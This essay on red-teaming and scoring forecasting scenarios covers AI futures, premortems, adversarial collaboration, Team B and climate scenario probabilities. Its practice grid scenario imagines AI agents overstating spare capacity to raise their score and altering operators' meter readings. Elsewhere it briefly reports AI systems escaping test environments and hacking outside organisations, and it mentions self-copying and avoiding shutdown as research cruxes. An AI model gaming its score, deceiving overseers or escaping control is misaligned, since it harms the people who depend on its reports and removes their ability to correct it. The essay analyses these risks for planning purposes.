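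The November 2026 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same post calls for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies bring about a pause and 2027 ends without an AI that outdoes human researchers, the missed date will be little evidence of whether the forecasters were right. It is fair for them to rely on this condition because they stated it in advance. But it would help if they said now how long a pause would have to last, and how many companies would have to join it, to count as substantial.

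## Red-teaming a scenario before it is used

The physicist titotal published faults in the model behind *AI 2027* in June 2025, a month after the American vice president said he had read the story. A red team looks for such faults before anybody relies on a scenario. It consists of people assigned to attack a plan, a scenario or its assumptions, or to play the adversary. For a short scenario, six steps are enough:

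1. State the conclusion that the scenario serves, as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. List the assumptions that carry it, meaning those without which the ending would change.
3. Reverse each assumption in turn and write down what happens instead.
4. Ask an opponent to write the strongest rival scenario from the same facts.
5. Let someone with the opposite interest choose the adversary's moves.
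6. Record which conclusions survive, which fail and which nobody can settle yet.

### A blackout in 2029

The following invented scenario can be used to practise red-teaming. By 2029 a country's grid company lets AI agents balance electricity supply and demand. The company scores the agents on cost, and they learn to score better by overstating spare capacity. The human operators see only the agents' figures. In a cold week in January demand exceeds supply, the grid collapses, and ten million homes have no power for three days. Afterwards the energy ministry regrets not having banned AI from control rooms.

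**Step 1.** The scenario is meant to show that the ministry should ban the agents. Stated as a claim that could be false, the argument is that long blackouts are less likely with a ban than with the agents. The scenario describes only what happens with the agents.

In step 2, the team deletes one detail at a time and checks whether the ending still follows. The ending depends on four assumptions, but not on the year or the number of homes.

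**Step 3.** The team reverses those four:

| Assumption | Reversed | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agents overstate spare capacity | They report it accurately | Operators see the shortage coming and cut off one district at a time for two hours |
| Operators see only the agents' figures | They also have their own meters | They notice the gap and buy power from abroad |
| Nobody can restart the grid quickly | Staff have practised restarting it by hand | Power returns in six hours |
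| Human operators would have coped | They would have missed the shortage too | The blackout happens despite the ban |

Reversing any of the first three prevents the three-day blackout, and reversing the last removes the case for a ban. The team has also found that giving the operators their own meters would be a less drastic remedy than a ban.

**Step 4.** An engineer at the grid company, who wants to keep the agents, writes the rival scenario. In it, the ministry bans them in 2027. In the same cold week, two tired night-shift operators overlook one warning among hundreds, and the country loses power for three days. Her story is as coherent as the first. To choose between them, the ministry needs to know how often people and agents miss a shortage, which it could find out by testing both on records of past winters.

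The first author wanted a ban and also decided what the agents did. Now the engineer chooses the agents' moves, which must improve their score. She has them buy reserve power before the cold week, because the fine for a blackout would cost more than years of false reports could save. The ending therefore depends on whether the score includes the fine, which the scenario never mentions.

The red team must also test the idea of separate meters. A security researcher who favours a ban plays the agents and has them alter the meters' readings, which travel over the same network. So the meters help only if the agents can't reach them.

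**Step 6.** The team writes down the results:

- "The agents will cause a three-day blackout" fails, because it needs several assumptions that nobody has checked.
- "A ban would make long blackouts less likely" stays open until someone compares people with agents.
- "Operators need readings that the agents can't alter, and practice in restarting the grid by hand" survives. The practice helps in the engineer's scenario as well.

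The ministry can learn from this what to investigate and what it can sensibly do in the meantime, but not how likely a blackout is.

### Finding the hidden assumptions

Steps 2 and 3 are close to what intelligence analysts call a key-assumptions check. The analysts list the assumptions behind an estimate, then ask why each should be true and what would show it to be false. The list is likely to be incomplete, because people rarely notice assumptions that seem obvious to them. Nobody in the example thought of the fine until the engineer had to work out the agents' goals.

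One way to lengthen the list is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Team members separately write down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention, and then take turns reading them out. In one of Klein's cases, a man who had been silent until then pointed out that some military software would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

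Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins checked the 1989 study that Klein cited and found that people had thought of about 30% more reasons, but the researchers had not assessed whether the reasons were any good.

Premortems reduce confidence in a plan. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a response to a security breach, while imagining that the response had succeeded made no clear difference. But a drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Carroll's students thought an election result more likely after picturing it, and people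 who picture a failure may lose confidence in a good plan for the same reason.

I think the best evidence would be a test against something that really went wrong, and a study by Gallop and colleagues comes close. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The case was historical, so the researchers knew which risks the real project had missed. Teams that used a premortem found more of those risks than teams that brainstormed, and proposed more useful changes.

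Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made participants less overconfident. It also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on bad luck or the weather, and they did no more to improve their results than participants who hadn't done one.

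In a premortem, people normally imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, which gives them reasons to expect trouble. A red team testing a warning can reverse the exercise. For example, everyone could imagine that it is 2030 and the predicted blackout never happened, then explain why.

### Pretended opponents and real ones

Step 4 calls for an opponent. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has argued for years that asking a colleague to pretend to disagree doesn't work, though it would be easier than finding a real opponent. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat at computers, separated by partitions, and discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages that appeared to come from the other members were scripted, and in the script one member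 sometimes argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this member meant it, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

The arguments were identical, but participants who thought the dissent was sincere had more ideas of their own and weighed both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, looked for a form of devil's advocacy that works. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the script and one known to agree with it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to find more and better solutions to a management problem. Even the advocate who agreed with the script had no significant effect once people knew she had been assigned the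 role. Nemeth suspects that people don't try to persuade someone who is playing a role, and so never seriously consider that they may be wrong. She has the same doubt about red teams.

Other researchers have found that role-playing can help. Roberto (2012) and two colleagues gave groups a mystery in which each member held different clues, and groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, supports Nemeth in finding that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups looking only for information that suited them. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to put money into a losing choice when they had both members who already disagreed and a member playing devil's advocate.

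An assigned critic seems to help when someone in the group already has the missing fact or a different opinion and needs an excuse to raise it, but does little when everyone agrees. That would explain most of these results, though it is only a guess because the tasks differ. It suggests that a campaign group should ask someone from industry to write its rival scenario, and that an AI company should ask one of its critics.

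If no opponent is willing to take part, a long written critique may be the next best thing. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz how the investment firm Finchwood Capital does this. After its staff decide to buy a share, one of them spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and has to answer questions about the argument. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to having a real dissenter.

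### When opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to work out together what evidence would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They considered how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

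The participants read, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

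Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

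That sounds feeble, but people can't expect in advance to change their minds in a particular direction. In one illustration, a worried participant at 25% sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. She would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. On average she stays where she is:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A single question that was sure to bring the two sides together would already have done so.

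The groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic not until 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

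The study had only twenty-two participants, which limits what it can show. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the effective altruism movement suggested the worried experts, so those experts may not represent everyone who worries about AI.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with far fewer resources, using software to map the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen next, not about morals. If so, a rival scenario can be useful because it can set one causal claim against another.

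The most useful product of a red team is its list of cruxes, which belongs in the record beside the conclusions that nobody could settle. Whether anyone changes their mind is a poor measure of the exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. For them, the AI systems that broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked outside organisations ought to count for more than any scenario.

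### Writing the plan out

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, uses scenarios to test policies. It asks anyone with a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Many proposals fail this test. Some are slogans with no content. Others depend on a bad analogy. For example, retraining displaced workers is sensible when a machine takes one kind of job, but not if the machine can also do the jobs they are training for. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out what the winner does during the year before China catches up.

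A second question, "Is the world in equilibrium?", helps identify stories in which somebody fails to act in their own interest for no stated reason, such as two countries that sign a treaty and never look for a way to cheat. A reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The objection is fair, but a writer can at least state when a president is acting on a whim.

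The test revealed a problem in its inventors' own scenario, *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could program better than any human, but neither country could check whether the other had paused, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and this changed what they wanted governments to do now. An essay in favour of a pause could have left the problem out.

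Red-teaming didn't catch every problem in *AI 2040*. In an August 2026 podcast for Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo said he possibly regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely.

The AI Futures Project says that passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good, and warns that writing a story can make its author too confident in it. When people test each other's proposals, whoever picks the background story can also decide which policies fail, so an opponent should pick one too. In its post, the project imagines a law that makes AI companies liable for harm, places it in the events of *AI 2027*, and finds that it hardly matters once two companies are racing with AI they can't trust. The project concedes that the same law might matter a great deal in a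 world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI.

Software can supply background stories that no one in the room would have chosen. To use the scenario generator Polyscene, an analyst writes down the actors, what each wants, what each can do and which facts can't both be true. This is useful to a red team mainly because all the assumptions are written down, so anyone can reverse one and run the program again. A run took about eight seconds on the six-country conflict model.

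The program's sets of stories need red-teaming as well. Polyscene rejects any story that ends as convention would expect, because planners want scenarios to be challenging. In the six-country model the conventional ending was peace, so all eight of the endings it returned contained at least one war. A minister who took them for the full range of possibilities would conclude that war was certain. (An analyst can switch the rule off.)

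Polyscene can also leave out events in ways that make its scenarios too reassuring. Abdelwahed and colleagues ran it on the Suez Canal as of January 2021, with a limit of five events. Its scenarios included the canal closing and ships diverting, both of which happened. None included a production line stopping, which needed a longer chain of events than the limit allowed, but Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin all halted European plants in January 2024. The Panama Canal model had no railway, so it could not produce the rail route that the shipping company Maersk used during a drought. Abdelwahed and colleagues write that the set of scenarios "inherits" the analyst's choices.

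### Team B

People can use a red team to reach a conclusion they have already chosen. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed American intelligence was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. Its chairman wrote to President Gerald Ford that August to propose a rival analysis. The board tried again in April 1976, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. George Bush, the new director of the CIA, approved the experiment that May, although Fandom's *Team B*, a wiki history, says his top analysts had argued against it.

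Outside experts formed three panels with access to the secret data. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet air defences, and the third the aims of Soviet leaders. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel, which became known as Team B, and helped recruit its members. A memo in the CIA's files, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), records that he hoped to enlist Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official who had warned about Soviet power since 1950. Nitze joined as an adviser.

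The panel's instructions, like its membership, favored a more alarming conclusion. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review of the exercise, explains that the study was to determine whether the data could reasonably support a "more threatening" view than the official one. No panel was assigned to test whether the data could support a less threatening view.

Team B delivered its report in December 1976. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that official analysts had gone wrong by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have deployed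 one anyway. If finding nothing is treated as a sign of a hidden weapon, no search could rule one out.

Later reviews mostly went against Team B. In a 1989 review, the CIA concluded that even its own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, who thought it "not surprising" that a panel with ominous assumptions had reached ominous findings.

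Team B's defenders have a case. Pipes's essay *Team B*, written ten years later, presents the episode as one reason American strategy moved away from relying on the threat of mutual destruction. This shows that the panel had influence, or at least that policy moved in its direction, but not that it was right. The NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, argues more convincingly that the panel identified real faults in how analysts worked, such as rivalry between agencies and a habit of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation, and that some of those faults persist. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, but it agreed that outside review was legitimate and that some of the criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions.

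The committee objected that the board and Bush had set up the exercise so that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, went further and thought it futile to ask outsiders for an independent analysis of objectives at all. That seems too strong, but the choice of people does matter far more for judging objectives than for judging a missile's accuracy, because accuracy leaves traces that analysts can measure, while the same missile can fit almost any theory of what its owners want.

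Pipes's panel did the job it was given. A one-sided brief can be useful to a reader who also has the opposing brief, but nobody wrote one. A panel looking for a more threatening view will probably find one whether or not the threat is greater, so its report is little evidence that the threat is greater. Bush could have commissioned a second panel to look for a less threatening view, or let the board's critics choose half the members. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this when it recruited eleven people from each side.

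Secrecy made the problem worse. Newspapers reported the alarming conclusion by the end of December 1976, but the text remained classified until the early 1990s, so for about fifteen years most people who heard about it could not examine its reasoning. When a red-team report has to stay secret, the sponsor can still publish who was on the team, who chose them, what it asked them to do and which attacks failed.

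The same arrangement can also produce complacency. An AI company could invite experts who already admire its work, ask them only whether fears about its next model are exaggerated, and announce that its safety scenario "survived red-teaming". Or it could choose a hostile team and then overrule its damaging moves, as the American command did with Van Riper in 2002. A reader of such an announcement should ask what findings would have made the scenario fail, and whether the company would have published them.

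## Rules for publishing, scoring and withdrawing scenarios

When the IPCC published its emissions scenarios in 2000, it declined to say how likely any of them was. The scenario writers called the six main ones "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely. Climate models using the full set projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that if experts give no probabilities, readers will supply their own.

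That July, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper noted in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* that the IPCC had given no odds, so they treated 35 scenarios as equally likely. From 109,375 runs of a simple climate model, they estimated a 90% probability that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C and a 0.6% chance that it would exceed 5.8°C. They wrote that the assumption of equal odds needed further study.

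Estimating a future's probability by counting scenarios makes the answer depend on how many of each kind the writers produced. Suppose 5 of 35 scenarios involve heavy coal use. A reader who counts gives that future a probability of 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. If the writers add five more heavy-coal scenarios, the figure rises to 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, without any new evidence about coal use.

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped develop the IPCC scenarios, defended the decision not to assign probabilities to them. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". In their view, social futures cannot be assigned probabilities as physical processes can, because they depend on what people choose.

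*Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, part of a report for the US government's climate research programme, answers the arguments against giving scenarios probabilities. One is that a future described as "high growth, little globalisation" is too loosely defined for anyone to say exactly what a probability would refer to. Authors can still say that one such future seems more likely than another. A second is that social change is unknowable. Yet demographers and economists routinely make projections with probabilities, and someone who knows less can give a wider range, though it may be too wide to use. A third is that users should judge the odds for themselves. That works for a few officials who can question the authors in person, but when a report has thousands of readers, authors who don't give their opinion of the odds are withholding something those readers need.

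Schneider's argument has a weakness too, because readers can also misuse expert probabilities. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warn that people treat such a number as a fact about the world when it summarises somebody's assumptions. They add that decision-makers find expert probabilities most credible when the numbers suit their own values. Schneider (2003) had already conceded part of this when he told a US Senate committee that probabilities for emissions scenarios were the next step for researchers, but that the answers would stay controversial and "assumption-bound" for a long time. His chart for the senators gave probabilities for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but none for the two emissions scenarios he combined them with.

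Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the decision. Analysts test a policy against many futures, find those in which it does badly, and work out how likely these would have to be before another policy became the better choice. For example, if a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, it pays for itself on average when:

probability of the loss > 1 ÷ 20 = 5%

Two experts who put the probability at 10% and 40% can then agree on the precaution without settling their dispute, but two who put it at 2% and 10% can't. The method can also be abused by inflating the loss. Raising it from $20 billion to $2 trillion lowers the threshold to 0.05%, and then almost any frightening story will justify the precaution. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because analysts choose which futures and policies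 to test.

### Probabilities for AI scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered giving likelihoods for its 2025 scenarios about advanced AI but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. The five scenarios have two endings each. One ending includes an invasion of Taiwan, and in another people lose control of AI. A reader who treats all ten endings as equally likely will give each of these a 10% chance, which reflects only the number of endings CFG chose to write.

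*The future of AI*, in which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) presents the five scenarios, lists among its main points that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Since CFG was willing to make that judgement, it could also have ranked the five scenarios by likelihood.

A scenario can change its own probability by changing what its readers do, and this supports Grubler and Nakicenovic's side of the argument more strongly for AI than for climate. The US climate report treated this effect as a minor problem for global emissions, which few readers can influence much. But a handful of companies and governments largely set the pace of AI, and some of their leaders read scenarios about it. Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting for RAND, point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may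 reduce investment or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. Chipmakers then built their plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Leaving out the probability doesn't solve this, because a minister can start a race just as easily after reading a scenario that gives no odds.

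The estimate authors should give therefore depends on what they publish. If they forecast a single quantity, such as the date when AI will reach a stated score on a test, they can give a probability for each date and state their assumptions, for example that governments don't intervene. For a long story involving a treaty, a war and an election, a rough ranking against the alternatives is about as much as anyone can defend. Authors can evade either requirement by writing "could" throughout, or by giving a range so wide that nothing would fall outside it.

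### Disclosing interests

Publishers can require authors to disclose who paid for a scenario, which of their assets would gain or lose value if readers believed it, and which policy they want. This makes it harder to pass off advocacy as neutral analysis. The disclosure has to come before people rely on the work. Sarma and colleagues describe a case where it came late. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the public and the mathematicians who contributed problems only found this out on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test.

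RAND's review also criticises Meta for entering a specially tuned version of a model, different from the one it released, in a public ranking. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

A disclosure can be true but too vague to help readers judge bias. "The authors may hold positions in companies mentioned" could describe investors who gain if the shares rise or investors who gain if they fall, whereas "We profit if these shares fall" shows the likely direction of bias. Long lists of donors can be similarly vague. RAND's review says that operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for the work, but it refers readers to a list of donors for the whole research centre, which doesn't show whose money paid for this study.

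RAND disclosed more about how it wrote the review. The language models GPT-5.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) drafted most of the text. Human researchers set the direction and checked every reference. They corrected citations to nonexistent papers, outdated facts and claims worded more confidently than in their sources. They noticed no consistent bias in the errors but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots.

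All three models come from companies whose progress the review discusses, which fits poorly with its own advice about independence. Nothing suggests that this changed the conclusions, and readers can consider the possibility only because RAND disclosed the models.

### Labels that stay with the numbers

In 2003 the Global Business Network, a consulting firm, wrote a worst-case scenario of sudden climate change for a small planning office in the Pentagon. In it, Europe cools by about 6°F by 2020, and shortages of food, water and energy produce 400 million migrants. The firm said the scenario pushed the boundaries of what was plausible. *Fortune* reported on it early in 2004. A few weeks later the London *Observer* claimed to have obtained the report secretly and used it to attack American climate policy, and other newspapers suggested that somebody had suppressed it. The Pentagon office replied,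 correctly, that the report was a consultant's speculation and not government policy.

A statement of purpose on the first page does little to prevent this, because reporters quote the numbers without it. The statement has to be part of each figure and caption, as in "400 million migrants (worst case, likelihood not estimated)". The US climate report suggests another protection, which is to publish an extreme case only alongside several moderate ones.

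Authors can use a scenario's label to avoid accountability. Some print "illustrative" in small type under a chart with figures to one decimal place. Others claim credit for a prediction if the scenario proves right, but call it "not a prediction" if it proves wrong. Authors should have to state in advance whether a scenario is a prediction.

### Different causes as well as different sizes

If a city publishes scenarios for a mild, a medium and a severe river flood, many readers will take the medium one as the forecast, and none will learn from them that a dam upstream could burst. Sponsors can prevent this by asking for scenarios that differ in cause as well as severity.

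CFG did this well, and it published its method. It began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to keep very capable systems aligned, and whether at least 20 countries agree on limits. Each factor was either true or false, which gives:

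2⁹ = 512 combinations

The team removed those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with 20 outside experts. The five resulting scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research becomes automated and whether one developer or many lead the field.

The team's choice of what to remove matters a lot, because ruling out one pair of values eliminates a quarter of the combinations, or 128. CFG ruled out a government-led arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not become enough of a security priority. But governments can race towards something they only expect, as the United States did when it began its atomic bomb project before anyone had a bomb.

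CFG also left out futures in which companies release powerful models for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It says it omitted this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That choice is reasonable for emergency planning, but it leaves a serious gap for an official deciding whether to ban such releases, because disaster follows in every CFG scenario where the most powerful models are freely available.

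To avoid commercial influence, CFG invited no one with direct ties to industry. But its experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and it used that project's estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Any resemblance between CFG's fast scenarios and *AI 2027* is therefore not independent support for either.

Because CFG published its reasoning, readers can find these problems as well as slips, such as defining a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. A sponsor who wants to evade the rule can commission alternatives that nobody would take seriously, or give every scenario a different cause and the same remedy. Users can ask for at least one scenario in which the sponsor's preferred policy fails.

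### Indicators and scores

Authors who say in advance what readers should see by a certain date if a scenario is coming true can't reinterpret the scenario later. CFG came close to doing this. For each scenario, it estimated yearly scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks on which a score of 1 represents a strong human solution. Scores rise by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. After two years the two groups should be 0.2 to 0.4 apart, enough for readers to tell which is closer to the truth. But CFG calls the figures demonstrative and says they are not predictions, so it makes no commitment that others could score.

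The easiest way to evade this rule is to choose indicators that will appear anyway. For example, spending on data centres might have a 90% chance of rising if AI is about to take off and an 80% chance if it is about to stall. The likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so readers would learn almost nothing from a rise. Authors can also choose an indicator that only an AI company can measure.

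Sarma and colleagues want governments to set triggers for reconsidering their plans. For example, if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or does more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes they have decades. Officials would need company data and a definition of "substantially automated" to tell whether the second trigger had been met. The review also warns against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger requires officials to meet and reconsider their plans. They could still meet and do nothing, so they should also have to publish the reasons for their decision.

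Public scoring discourages exaggeration in both directions. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect these scores:

| Stated probability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 40% (too calm) | 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30 |
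| 70% (honest) | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% (too alarmed) | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

The penalty is the same for understating a risk as for overstating it. A forecaster can still get a good score by answering only easy questions or leaving out failed forecasts, so someone else should choose the questions and keep the full list of forecasts.

Since nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself, RAND's review recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. In an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin and kept doing so in the second year, while machine-learning researchers improved. Such results give some reason to listen to one group more than another, though being right about next year's test scores doesn't guarantee being right about 2040.

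The review also recommends that outsiders rebuild the most influential forecasting models, vary their assumptions, and use red teams to look for conditions in which the predictions fail. It found that this rarely happens. Some forecasts are scored, however. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments on questions with definite answers, and the AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027*, though it wrote that scenario itself.

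### When to withdraw a scenario

In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, and a shortage of investment keeps companies from training ever-larger models. Neither has happened. An official who finds the scenario today could still take it as one of five outcomes that are still possible, and the most reassuring of them. CFG states that it stopped updating the content in April 2025, which helps, but its published method has no rule for withdrawing a scenario.

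RAND's review went out of date even faster. In April 2026 it described the leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, and by September they were scoring 94%. The review had warned that annual assessments might be too slow.

A withdrawal rule could require a review on a fixed date, and an earlier one if an assumption behind the scenario's ending turns out to be false. The climate researchers who retired RCP8.5 explained why and published replacements, but they did so nine years after critics challenged its assumptions about coal use. A review every two years would have forced them to answer that criticism sooner.

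Publishers can evade such a rule by quietly deleting an embarrassing scenario, which also removes it from their record, or by renaming an old scenario and restarting its scoring period. They should therefore keep the original online and mark it with the date and reason for its withdrawal. Opponents may present the withdrawal as a confession, as Donald Trump did with RCP8.5, so the notice should also list which claims have failed and which are still open. For Plateau, it would state that AI did not stall by the end of 2026 but could still stall later.
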